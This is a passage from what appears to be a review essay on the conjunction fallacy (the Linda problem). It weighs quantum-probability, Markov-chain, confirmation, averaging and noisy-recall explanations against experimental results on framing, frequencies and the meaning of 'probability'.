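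The rise from 9 to 11 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and it looks too small to satisfy the conjunction rule. If the rule holds among questions asked together, the figure for bank tellers on the combined screen must be at least as high as the figure for feminist bank tellers. When Chandrashekar and colleagues asked a similar question, the average for "bank tellers and feminists" was 18.8, well above 11. The comparison is rough, because theirs was an ordinary average from a different sample.

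The experiment also makes this defence hard to apply to direct tests. Pothos and colleagues assume that "bank teller" takes on its new meaning when it appears on the same screen as the feminist question. In Tversky and Kahneman's direct tests, T appeared on the same page as T&F. By the same reasoning, T should have had its new meaning there, and ranking T&F above it would still be a mistake.

Pothos and colleagues do give convincing examples in which asking a question changes the answer. Baby Eve sleeps on her front 90% of the time, but her parents wake her whenever they check on her. If nobody has checked, the chance that she is on her back at eleven is 10%. If a check at ten makes her roll from her front to her back half the time, the chance that her parents find her on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is 45%. This does not break the conjunction rule, because "on her back at eleven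 after a check" and "on her back at eleven without one" are different events. The Linda problem is different, because a reader cannot change Linda's job by thinking about her.

Pothos and colleagues accept this difference. They credit the psychologist Steven Sloman with the point that something like a public register could settle whether Linda is a bank teller, and they classify the usual judgement as an error. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, also conclude that "the judgment is still irrational", even though the quantum model explains it. They suggest that people may mistakenly treat compatible questions as incompatible, perhaps because this takes less effort than keeping track of every combination.

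### Black shoes

In *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, Tentori and Crupi (2013) argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum approach or give it only limited support. They propose instead that people respond to how strongly the description confirms the added claim.

With a colleague, they had also proposed a thought experiment in which the added claim is that Linda owns black shoes. Almost all women do, so this is more probable than her being a feminist, and still is if she is a bank teller. Yet we would expect people to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller who owns black shoes.

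The two-dimensional model cannot produce that ranking if both added claims are incompatible with the bank job. In two dimensions, the probability of one answer after another depends only on the angle between their axes, so it is the same in either order. "Black shoes" is more probable than "feminist" after "teller", so "teller" is more probable after "black shoes" than after "feminist". Since "black shoes" is also more probable than "feminist" initially, the conjunction with shoes must be more probable.

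Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, reply that the two-dimensional version was only an illustration. They offer a model with four dimensions, one for each combination of having or not having black shoes and being or not being a bank teller, which makes those two questions compatible. The reader needs a different set of axes to think about feminism. The model gives probabilities of 0.07 for "bank teller", 0.06 for "black shoes and bank teller", and 0.29 for "feminist and then bank teller".

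This shows that the shoes example does not refute quantum models in general. But the result depends on the choice of which questions are compatible, and Busemeyer and colleagues grant that one can call this choice "somewhat post hoc". They justify it by saying that people have plenty of experience of shoes and jobs together but perhaps less of jobs and feminism, though it isn't obvious that most people's experience differs in this way.

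Another of their examples shows how much these numbers differ from ordinary probabilities. Tentori and Crupi's group had asked about a Russian woman who might live in New York and might be an interpreter. The quantum model gives 0.05 for living in New York, 0.20 for being an interpreter and living there, and 0.06 for not being an interpreter and living there. The last two cases cover every way she could live in New York, yet each has a value higher than 0.05.

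Busemeyer and colleagues see the theory's range as its main advantage. It also predicts that people will judge "feminist or bank teller" less probable than "feminist". In the worked example, the chance of saying no to the teller question and then no to the feminist question is 0.40, so "feminist or bank teller" gets the remaining 0.60, which is below the 0.75 for "feminist". Experiments have found this error with the same events that produce the conjunction effect.

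### Classical models with the same result

In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Sean Tull and Masanao Ozawa ask which kinds of model can produce the effect. A process theory is a general mathematical framework for systems and the operations on them, with classical and quantum probability as special cases. Like Busemeyer's group, they treat the conjunction as a "yes" to one question followed by a "yes" to the other.

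They prove that no model can show the effect if answering a question does not disturb the reader's state. The argument resembles the proof of the conjunction rule. "Yes to F and then yes to T" cannot be more probable than "yes to T, after any answer to F". If answering F does not disturb the reader's state, the second probability equals that of "yes to T" when T is asked alone.

A disturbance can also be classical. Tull and Ozawa give an example with two states, "yes" and "no", in which each question moves the reader between states at random and the reader's answer is the new state. Such a process is a Markov chain, which Kolmogorov discussed in 1933. In the worked example, suppose the reader starts in "no". The feminist question moves them to "yes" with probability 0.75. The teller question moves a reader in "no" to "yes" with probability 0.03 and keeps a reader in "yes" there with probability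 0.41. T asked alone then has a probability of 0.03, and F followed by T has 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31. With a third state for readers who have not yet answered a question, such a chain can reproduce the whole table above.

This chain obeys every law of classical probability, including the conjunction rule. It produces the effect because 0.03 and 0.31 belong to different sequences of questions. So ordinary probability theory can still hold for Linda even if the feminist question changes how people think about the bank job. The measure over people's answers just has to take account of which questions they have already answered.

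Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical Markov model exists for any data from questions asked in sequence, provided that later questions do not affect earlier answers. They add that a quantum model might still be the better explanation if it used fewer adjustable parameters, since the classical models from their proof largely store the data. To rule out classical models altogether, researchers would need evidence from two judgements made in parallel, and nobody has yet found a suitable case.

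Tull and Ozawa also prove that the standard quantum models cannot combine order effects with stable answers. In the worked example, someone who has said yes to the feminist question and yes to the teller question has only a 41% chance of saying yes if asked again whether Linda is a feminist. Most people would surely repeat the answer they gave a moment ago. More general quantum models can avoid this problem, but so can classical ones.

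### Changing state or learning something?

The change of state in a quantum model can raise a probability further than ordinary learning can. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 3% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 75% chance that she is a feminist. If the reader then learns that she is a feminist, conditionalisation can raise the chance that she is a bank teller to at most 0.03/0.75, or 4%. In the quantum example, that chance rises to 41%.

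If learning that Linda is a feminist would make the bank job more probable, learning that she isn't must make it less probable. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the original 3%. In the quantum example, that average is 46%. Answering the feminist question makes the bank job more probable whichever answer the reader gives, although the reader has learned nothing about Linda.

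Researchers could test this by asking one group only whether Linda is a bank teller, and another group whether she is a feminist and then whether she is a bank teller. Participants might take the feminist question as a hint, so the experimenter could draw it at random from a box in front of them. People who change their minds only in response to evidence should then say yes to the teller question equally often in both groups. A large difference would suggest a change of state, though a Markov chain could explain it as well as a quantum model. Asking the feminist question again at the end would help separate the two explanations, because frequent changes of answer would favour the standard quantum models.

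Order matters in some surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 49% of respondents called both Bill Clinton and Al Gore honest when the question about Clinton came first, and 56% did when the one about Gore came first. The standard quantum models predict that the chance of giving the same answer to both questions is exactly equal in the two orders, which is called the QQ equality. In the table above, that chance is 0.41 in both orders. Busemeyer and colleagues report that 70 national surveys support this prediction. But the equality also holds in any model where order makes no difference, so it is evidence for quantum models only when order affects the answers.

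For conjunctions, they cite an experiment in which the effect appeared when people judged the conjunction first but not when they judged "bank teller" first. The quantum model predicts this, but so would a simpler explanation, that people who have just estimated the probability of "bank teller" are more likely to notice that the conjunction's can't be higher. The experiment also did not vary the order of the two simple questions, which is where the disturbance occurs in the model.

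Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018) tested that order directly in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*. In three experiments with 496, 302 and 354 students in France, participants read about Linda or similar characters and answered the two yes-or-no questions in one order or the other. The experimenters checked for the QQ equality and for an order effect, which every quantum model of this type needs to produce the conjunction effect. They also checked whether the probability of one answer after another was the same in both directions, as the simplest models require. The results conflicted with the models' predictions, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that this explanation of the effect probably fails. The quantum account assumes that people judge a conjunction by silently answering these same two questions, and the students who got the feminist question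 first answered them explicitly. This weakens a possible objection that answering yes or no is not the same as judging a probability.

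## Do judgements follow the change in the picture of the person?

The quantum models assume that answering a question about Linda disturbs the reader's state of mind. Maguire and colleagues need only the more ordinary assumption that learning each statement changes the reader's picture of her. They tested this in their 2014 preprint.

### Is Linda single?

They moved the two statements from the list of options into the description. They deleted the words saying that Linda is single, outspoken and very bright, and added a final sentence telling some students that she is a bank teller and others that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The students, 106 undergraduates at Maynooth, then estimated how likely she was to have each of the three deleted traits. They also answered three filler questions, such as whether she plays golf.

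| Trait | Average estimate when told T | Average estimate when told T&F |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 47% | 64% |
| Outspoken | 77% | 80% |
| Very bright | 59% | 63% |

Only the difference for "single" was statistically reliable. Students who knew about Linda's feminism pictured her somewhat differently, which supports the second premise of the argument from an uncertain model.

Maguire and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that classical probability could apply only if the two groups gave the same ratings. But the groups had learned different things about Linda, and conditioning a single probability measure on different information can easily produce different probabilities.

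Suppose 100 bank tellers fit the shortened description. Of these, 25 are active feminists and 75 are not, and 16 of the feminists and 31 of the others are single. Someone who knows only that Linda is one of the 100 should think there is a 47% chance that she is single, while someone who knows that she is one of the 25 feminists should think there is a 64% chance. These are the students' averages, even though T is four times as probable as T&F in this group. The two ratings don't have to match, because the laws of probability don't require feminist bank tellers to be as likely to be single as bank tellers in general.

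It is also unclear what the bank job contributed. According to the second premise, the job makes Linda seem more settled, but no group rated her without it. If students who knew nothing about her job would also have said 47%, the whole difference came from the mention of feminism. In the original problem, readers are told that Linda is single, so the only belief that clearly changed in this study can't change. Perhaps "single" stands for a broader impression that she hasn't settled down. But one might expect an activist to seem more outspoken too, and that rating hardly changed.

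The experiment's main gap is that nobody compared T with T&F, so we don't know whether the students whose picture of Linda depended most on her feminism would have been the ones to show the conjunction effect. To find out, the experimenters could have asked the same people to rate "single" under each statement and, separately, to say which statement was more probable. If a changing picture causes the effect, the effect should be more common among people whose two ratings differ more.

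### Mentioning feminism

Mentioning feminism can affect people's judgements about Linda even when it tells them nothing about whether she is a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had separate groups rate the statements. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to "bank teller" raised the average rating by 0.6 points, and the conjunction averaged another 0.6 points higher. Both differences were statistically reliable.

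Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people may have taken "whether or not" to indicate a weak inclination towards feminism. If so, people did respond to information about Linda, but they read that information into the wording.

This result supports Maguire's group in one way, because it suggests that just seeing a statement among the options can change a judgement, even though participants never learn that it is true.

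But the judgement that changed was about the bank job. If mentioning feminism makes that job seem more likely, it should do so for both statements when they appear on the same page. In the direct test that used the "whether or not" wording, both options mentioned feminism, yet students still rated the bank teller 3.8 on average and the feminist bank teller 5.1. That gap of 1.3 is about twice the gap of 0.6 between the separate groups. These were different students doing slightly different tasks, so the exact sizes may not mean much, but mentioning feminism in both options did not close the gap.

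### Confirmation

Maguire's group asks how the statements change the reader's picture of Linda, while other researchers have asked how her description changes the probability of the statements. They say that evidence confirms a hypothesis to the degree that it raises the hypothesis's probability. To measure this, they commonly divide the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and take the logarithm of the result.

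Suppose that, before reading the description, I think 5% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and one in ten of those is an active feminist, so T has a probability of 5% and T&F 0.5%. The description makes a bank job less likely, so I lower T to 3%. But I think a bank teller who fits the description has a two-thirds chance of being a feminist, so T&F rises to 2%. The description has disconfirmed T and confirmed T&F, although T is still more probable. If people judge by the change in probability rather than the resulting probability, they will prefer the conjunction.

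The chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* argues that something like this happens, and that the effect depends mainly on how strongly the evidence supports the added claim when the other claim is assumed to be true. In my example, the description raises the probability that Linda is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, from 10% to 67%.

It is hard to tell whether people respond to a claim's probability or to its confirmation, because the two usually go together. The claim that Linda is a feminist, for example, is both likely and well supported by her description. In 2013, Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo reported four experiments that separated probability from confirmation. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O.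 is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everyone owns one. But they thought the violin degree gave more support to the music lessons, and 83% of those who chose a conjunction chose the one with music lessons. Another problem gave no description of M. The options were that M. was Swiss, Swiss and able to ski, or Swiss with a driving licence. Participants thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to be able to ski, but 79% of those who chose a conjunction chose the one with skiing.

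This is a problem for any theory that predicts more conjunction effects whenever the added claim is more probable. The chapter includes Bovens and Hartmann's account of source reliability among these theories. However, participants could choose only one statement, so someone who thought both conjunctions about O. were more probable than "expert mountaineer" still had to pick one. We therefore can't infer from the 17% who chose the umbrella conjunction how common the effect would be if it were the only conjunction offered.

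Judging by surprise would give the same answer as judging by confirmation in the violin problem. Most readers would not expect a violinist to be an expert mountaineer, and music lessons bring O. closer to their original picture, while an umbrella does not. The Swiss problem is harder to explain this way because readers know nothing about M. at the start, so they have no earlier picture for skiing to restore.

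Tentori's group also has evidence that people judge support better than they judge probability. They asked 200 students at University College London questions such as whether they had freckles or liked cigars. From the answers, they calculated how probable each trait was for a male or female student, and how much knowing the student's sex changed that probability, which is the support. Other students at the college then estimated both quantities for 56 combinations of sex and trait, twice, 7–10 days apart. Their estimates of support were more accurate and more consistent than their estimates of probability. They also predicted the direction of the students' errors about probability, as we would expect if people partly judge support when asked for probability.

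### Is support what matters?

The music lessons are also more relevant than the umbrella, since someone who has just said that O. studied the violin might naturally go on to mention music lessons but would hardly mention an umbrella. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*, point out that the 2013 experiments did not control for this difference. In two experiments, they made an added claim relevant to the conversation without changing its probability or confirmation, and the conjunction effect became more common. So confirmation cannot be the only cause, and some of the effect attributed to it may have been due to relevance.

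The experiment by Fisk and colleagues, in which the amount of support did not predict the effect in Linda's story, raises a different doubt. In the three of its five stories that had a description, between 36% and 44% of people showed the effect. A statistical model based on people's ratings of support classified 61% of the judgements correctly, barely better than the 60% or so that would have been correct if it had predicted that nobody would show the effect.

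However, people who thought the description counted more strongly against the unlikely claim, such as that Linda works in a bank, were more likely to show the effect. Maguire's group would expect this, because a job that fits Linda badly should change people's picture of her more. But anyone who thinks that people simply mix a low probability with a high one would expect it too.

The other two stories had no description, and support for one claim came from the other claim. For example, participants judged whether Tom, a man from a health survey, was over 55, had had a heart attack, or both. The effect appeared in 32.5% of judgements. In these stories, more support did go with more conjunction effects, but only when the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

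The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Fisk and colleagues chose added claims that the evidence supported, and compared people who saw more support with people who saw less. Tentori, Crupi and Russo compared a claim that had support with one that had little or none. Perhaps some support is necessary but more makes little difference. Fisk and colleagues looked for such a threshold among 41 people who had judged at least one of the added claims to be unsupported. Of these, 22% showed the pattern that the confirmation account predicts, the proportion expected by chance.

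Jönsson and Assarsson (2016), in *A problem for confirmation theoretic accounts of the conjunction fallacy*, object that confirmation cannot explain a related error. People judge "All sofas have backrests" to be more likely than "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". The first statement is in effect a conjunction of the second and "All other sofas have backrests", so people are judging a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts.

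Nobody has given these people any evidence about sofas, so it is unclear what could confirm either statement. Jönsson and Assarsson consider and reject four replies a defender of confirmation might give, including that people search their own knowledge for evidence.

A changing picture might explain the sofa judgements better. "Uncomfortable handmade sofas" probably makes people think of odd sofas, some without backrests, that they didn't think of when they read "all sofas". But then the judgement would be an oversight, because "all sofas" already included the odd ones, just as bank tellers already include feminist bank tellers.

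### Without a description

If the conjunction effect depends on a clash between the description and an unlikely claim, it should disappear without a description. It nearly disappeared in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in which the person was identified only as a "31-year-old woman", but other researchers have found that a substantial effect remains.

*The Conjunction Effect* (Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1996 experiment about a man called Ralph. Some students read that he was "not especially creative" and "somewhat compulsive and dull". Others read only that he was 34 and that they knew nothing else about him. Both groups then rated how likely it was that Ralph was a building inspector, that he played in a heavy-metal band, and that he was a building inspector who played in a heavy-metal band. The effect appeared in 78% of students who had read the description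 and 41% of those who had not.

In a more recent study by Marshall and Meins, 130 psychology undergraduates first rated statements about four people when they knew only the people's names. They then read the descriptions and rated the same statements again, but could not look back at their earlier answers.

| Person | Students showing the effect with only a name | Students showing the effect after the description |
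|---|---|---|
| Linda | 19% | 45% |
| Bill | 19% | 40% |
| Ollie | 13% | 43% |
| Ashleigh | 21% | 49% |

All the students rated the statements before the description and again after it, so some of the increase could come from answering the questions a second time. But Ralph's description made a similar difference in separate groups of students, so the increase is probably real.

Marshall and Meins also tested children, using stories suited to their age. The rates for 4- and 5-year-olds were 42–48% before they heard about the characters and 41–51% afterwards, close to what guessing would produce. The rates for 10- and 11-year-olds rose from 58–67% to 76–94%. A description therefore seems to have little influence until children have learned what to expect of different sorts of people.

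The conjunction effect that remains when participants are given only a name cannot come from the conjunction restoring an earlier picture of the person, because they had hardly any picture to restore. Adding a description increased the effect by 21–37 percentage points in these studies, and a defender of Maguire's group could still attribute that increase to a changing picture of the person.

But the description also changes the probabilities of the separate claims, and that may be enough to explain the effect. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991), in *Representativeness and conjoint probability*, ran two experiments to test whether the effect comes from how well a statement fits the person or from how people combine probabilities. They concluded that it comes mainly from using the wrong rules to combine probabilities, even in problems like Linda's. Fit seemed to matter only because it influenced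 how probable people thought each part was. On this view, Linda's description makes feminism seem likely and a bank job unlikely, and people then combine the two probabilities incorrectly, so the effect can occur even if their picture of her stays the same from one statement to the next.

The conjunction effect is rare in some problems that don't describe a person. *The conjunction fallacy in perception* reports an experiment in which 41 people learned rules about abstract visual features by watching a continuous stream of those features. They rarely judged combined features more probable than single ones, and making a feature more typical did not reliably change that. This fits the idea that the effect needs an uncertain picture of a person, but it also fits the simpler idea that people make fewer mistakes about things they have just seen many times.

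Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because seemingly minor details can change them a lot. In one experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, 57% of students showed the effect when they rated the conjunction before its parts, but only 31% did when they rated it last. That 26-point difference is as large as the one Linda's description made for Marshall and Meins's students.

### Averaging

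If people combine probabilities badly, they may be averaging them, which would make the conjunction seem more likely than its less likely part. In the version Håkan Nilsson and colleagues proposed in 2009, the less likely part gets more weight. With weights of 80% and 20%, for example, someone who thinks Linda is 10% likely to be a bank teller and 80% likely to be a feminist would judge her 24% likely to be both.

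Fisk and colleagues' average ratings show how uneven the weights may be. Linda's average rating was 39.5 out of 100 for being a bank teller, 70.3 for being a feminist and 43.7 for being both. Weighting the two parts equally would give 54.9, so an average of 43.7 requires putting about 86% of the weight on bank teller. The corresponding weight on the less likely claim is about 84% in Ollie's story and 94% in Bill's.

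If people averaged without error, everyone who thought one part less likely than the other would show the effect. Nilsson and colleagues therefore add random error to the model, which sometimes brings the estimate for the conjunction below the estimate for its less likely part.

Averaging also predicts the effect when people know the probabilities and have no description from which to form a picture of the person. In another experiment, Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues told students that there was an 80% chance that Bill was an accountant and a 20% chance that he played jazz, and asked how likely it was that both were true. The answer cannot be more than 20%, but an equal average would be 50%. Some students also read the usual description of Bill, while others saw only the percentages, and the effect appeared in both groups.

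Marshall and Meins's poker-chip task goes further because the second event concerns a different person. To win, a single player must draw a chip of a certain colour from a bag, while both members of a rival team must draw that colour from their own bags. One team member always has the same odds as the single player, so the team can never have the better chance. The students knew how many chips of each colour were in every bag, and rated each side's chance of winning.

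| Single player's chance | Team members' chances | Chance that both succeed | Equal average of the team's chances | Rated the team higher (82 students) | Rated the team higher (130 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 30% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 27% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 20% | 31% |

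This is not strictly a test of the conjunction rule, because the single player is not on the team. But judging the team more likely to win involves much the same mistake about how likely two events are to happen together.

The pattern is roughly what averaging predicts. Most students favoured the team in the first row, where its average is above the single player's chance. The fewest did in the last row, where its average is lower. In the middle rows, the two are equal, so small random errors could lead students to choose either one. Averaging can't fully explain the results, however, because 20–31% still favoured the team in the last row.

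None of these errors can come from a changed picture of the players, because their odds are printed on the page. However, students who made more errors about the chips made only slightly more about Linda and the others, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.22 in the two groups. Much of the error in judgements about people could therefore have causes specific to those judgements.

### Noisy recall

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts propose that people's beliefs do obey the laws of probability, but that random errors creep in when they consult their memories. Fisk and colleagues describe how this is supposed to work. To judge how probable an event is, a person goes through relevant memories and counts those in which it occurred. For each memory there is a small chance, d, of getting it wrong, either by missing the event or by counting it when it wasn't there. If the true probability is P, the average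 estimate is

> P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = d + (1 − 2d)P.

The first term covers the occurrences that the person counts correctly, and the second covers those counted by mistake. Errors therefore raise low estimates and lower high ones. Costello and Watts also assume that people make slightly more errors with conjunctions, because conjunctions are harder to check.

Suppose a reader thinks of 20 women similar to Linda, counts the bank tellers, then thinks of 20 more and counts the feminist bank tellers. T has a true probability of 10%, and the reader misclassifies 5% of the women. The last column of the table gives the chance that the second count is higher than the first.

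| | True probability of T&F | Average estimate of T&F (average for T: 14%) | Chance of rating T&F above T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the bank tellers are feminists | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 90% of the bank tellers are feminists | 9% | 13% | 37% |
| 90% are feminists, and errors about T&F rise to 10% | 9% | 17% | 52% |

The figures are only illustrative, but the rise from 15% to 37% is similar to the rise from 19% to 45% that Marshall and Meins found when students read about Linda. In the example, the description makes feminism more likely, which brings the true probability of T&F close to that of T, so a few mistakes are enough to reverse their order in the reader's judgement. The reader has a single probability measure, which none of the statements changes.

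The third row shows that a little extra error can make the conjunction higher even on average. To reach the 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found, readers would have to make more extra errors than this or go through many more memories.

Crupi and Tentori (2016) reply in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* that noise cannot explain the violinist results. If errors are equally common for both conjunctions, the more probable one should receive the higher estimate on average. Participants thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so they should have chosen the conjunction with the umbrella more often. Costello and Watts answer that their model can sometimes produce the opposite result, and that it predicts the rates of the effect better than confirmation does. The dispute seems unlikely to end while each side has results that fit its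 theory.

Neither noise nor averaging makes the higher rating for T&F correct. People who average are using the wrong rule, while people with noisy recall have a coherent set of beliefs about Linda but report it inaccurately, which is almost the opposite of having no single measure for her. Under both accounts, people can also change their estimate of how likely Linda is to be single when they learn she is a feminist, so the Maynooth ratings cannot rule either account out. A better test would compare the usual problem with one that settles in advance what readers know about women like Linda. Maguire and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a version involving a database.

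## Does the effect shrink when the model is fixed in advance?

If people prefer the conjunction because they are unsure what Linda is like, they should prefer it less often once that uncertainty is gone. Maguire and colleagues tested this in two experiments in a 2018 article. One presented Linda as a database record instead of a person, and the other had students bet repeatedly on a die. The conjunction effect was weaker with the record, and it shrank as the betting went on. But both experiments also changed things other than the students' uncertainty.

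### Linda as a database record

The participants in the first experiment were 191 second-year computer science students at Maynooth, who had taken introductory modules in logic, calculus and algebra. Maguire and colleagues gave 85 of them, chosen at random, a short description of Linda, who is 31 and single, has an IQ above 130, and studied philosophy. These students had to say which was more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist, and 64% chose the conjunction.

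The other 106 students read about programmers who filter a large social media database using "randomly selected parameters". The filter selects records with a philosophy degree, single marital status, an IQ above 130, the name Linda and an age of 31. By chance, it returns a single record. The students chose between a record that states the occupation "bank-teller" and one that states the occupation "bank-teller" and the political outlook "feminist". Both options were written like conditions in a database search. Only 39% chose the conjunction. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 25 percentage points between groups of this size.

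Maguire and colleagues argue that the filter is a complete description of a random process, like a die. Nothing in the record can change what we know about the filter, so the model stays fixed and the conjunction rule applies. They took the idea from a study in which people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. People did better when the numbers seemed to come from a jackpot machine, because they no longer assumed that someone had picked an informative example.

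But the filter fixes only how the programmers found the record. It leaves open how common each occupation is among matching records. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that one in ten or one in fifty of those records lists "bank-teller" as the occupation. If this record lists it, the student should be 83% sure that the figure is one in ten. The student has then learned about the database as well as the woman. Maguire and colleagues call uncertainty "subjective" when an outcome would change what the observer believes, and by that standard the filter version involves subjective uncertainty too.

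The new wording also makes it easier to see that one option includes the other. Computer science students know that adding a condition to a search can't produce more results. They also know that a search for bank tellers includes those who are feminists, so they should be less likely to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews studies of the ordinary problem in which an estimated 20–50% of participants read it that way.

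Other versions could have kept Linda as a person but written the options as database fields, or kept the filter but used ordinary English. Without these comparisons, participants seeing the class inclusion more clearly could explain the drop to 39% at least as well as a fixed model could.

The 39% also need explaining. They include the students who said they had been looking for the "closest match". Maguire and colleagues conclude that these students were still thinking of a real woman about whom much was unknown, so the conjunction rule still did not apply to them. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If choosing the conjunction shows that a student has not accepted the fixed model, nobody in the filter version can count as breaking the rule. It would have helped to ask the students, before they chose, whether they thought they could learn anything from the record's occupation.

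### A chance draw from 200 women

Hertwig and Gigerenzer had already tried something very similar with students in Salzburg. In one version, Linda is picked by chance from 200 women in an opinion poll who all share her features, including her student activism. This describes the selection as clearly as the filter does, but in ordinary English. Sixteen of the 24 students who read it still rated the conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

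| What the students read | What they had to do | Students showing the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linda's description | Rank the statements by probability | 88% (21 of 24) |
| Linda picked by chance from 200 similar women | Estimate each probability | 67% (16 of 24) |
| 200 women who share Linda's features | Say how many of the 200 fit each label | 13% (3 of 23) |
| Linda's description, then "imagine 200 women" who fit it | Say how many of the 200 fit each label | 20% (5 of 25) |
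| Linda's description, then "imagine women" who fit it | Choose a total and say how many fit each label | 16% (4 of 25) |

Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the difference between the first two rows to the task, because people show the effect less often when they estimate than when they rank. If so, picking Linda at random made little or no difference. Asking "how many" made a large difference, even when the students had first read about Linda as an individual. None of the versions gave the number of bank tellers or feminists among such women, so the students in the last three rows were no better informed than those in the second. This counts against the idea that a fixed model makes people follow the rule.

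Tversky and Kahneman found a similar result when they gave almost no information about the man being judged. They told 115 students that a health survey had covered a representative sample of men in British Columbia, and that Mr. F. had been chosen at random from the list of participants. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that Mr. F. was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack.

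In another version, the draw picked two unrelated men, and the conjunction was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and Mr. G. was over 55. The rate of the conjunction effect fell to 29% among 90 students. The selection was equally random in both versions, so doubts about it cannot explain the lower rate. The versions differed in that Mr. G.'s age, unlike Mr. F.'s own, did not help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

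### What people mean by "probability"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer think the word "probability" causes much of the trouble. In everyday language it can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. They asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements about Linda, and 15 showed the conjunction effect. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary participant who was not a native German speaker and did not know the word for "probability".

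The students gave 39 paraphrases, and only seven were mathematical. The most common were "possibility", with nine, and "correspondence", with six. Twelve of the 15 students who had shown the effect gave no mathematical paraphrase. When another 20 students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 paraphrases were mathematical, and none of these students showed the effect.

The explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, nobody needs Linda's description to see that T is at least as probable as T&F. Readers who assume the description is relevant will therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description useful.

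To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the description another use by asking some students to rate how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller before ranking the statements by probability. These students then had less reason to think that the probability question was also about fit. The effect fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cannot explain why it fell so much more when students thought aloud.

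Rating how typical Linda is adds no information about her, so the model of her was no more fixed than before. The result suggests that the students' understanding of the question changed, but it does not show that they had all recognised the conjunction rule. Sixteen of the students who did both tasks while thinking aloud ranked T&F last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but seven obeyed the rule because they thought nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller, which has little to do with the rule.

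The filter may also have changed the meaning of the question. If the programmers chose the search terms at random, the reader has no reason to treat them as hints. A question about database fields also looks like a logic exercise, especially to students who have taken a logic module. In 1997, the psychologists Donovan and Epstein had told participants to treat a set of problems that included the Linda problem as "essentially statistical problems" and not to let irrelevant information distract them. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, the rate of the effect was about 30 points lower than usual for the Linda problem, close to the 25-point drop in the filter experiment. But Donovan and Epstein did not think that misleading conversational cues were the main difficulty.

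If most people take "probable" to mean "plausible", Maguire's group is right that many people who choose the conjunction have made no mistake, but only because those people are answering a different question.

### Percentages and counts

The effect also appears when the question does not contain the word "probability". When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages of the men in the health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The effect was much smaller when they either told students that the survey had covered 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, or also asked about the men over 55 before asking about the conjunction.

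| | Without a question about men over 55 | With that question before the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% (of 147 students) | 31% (of 159) |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% (of 117) | 11% (of 360) |

A percentage of the men in a survey is a frequency, just as a number out of 100 is. Maguire and colleagues hold that questions about frequencies fix the model, so they should expect a low rate of the conjunction effect in all four versions. None of the versions gave the true figures, so students in the 11% group knew no more about heart attacks in British Columbia than those in the 65% group.

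Tversky and Kahneman suggest that giving a definite number of men encourages people to picture individuals, which makes it easy to see that the older men with heart attacks are only some of the men with heart attacks. Asking about the men over 55 probably helps in the same way, because people then think about both groups before they consider the overlap. This class-inclusion explanation fits all four figures.

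The 65% is also a problem for Hertwig and Gigerenzer, because they count "percentage" as one of the mathematical meanings of "probability". The students might still have misread the question as asking what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group that question, and the average answer was 59%. The students who had shown the effect gave an average of only 45% for the conjunction, so they had not all answered that question instead, though some may have.

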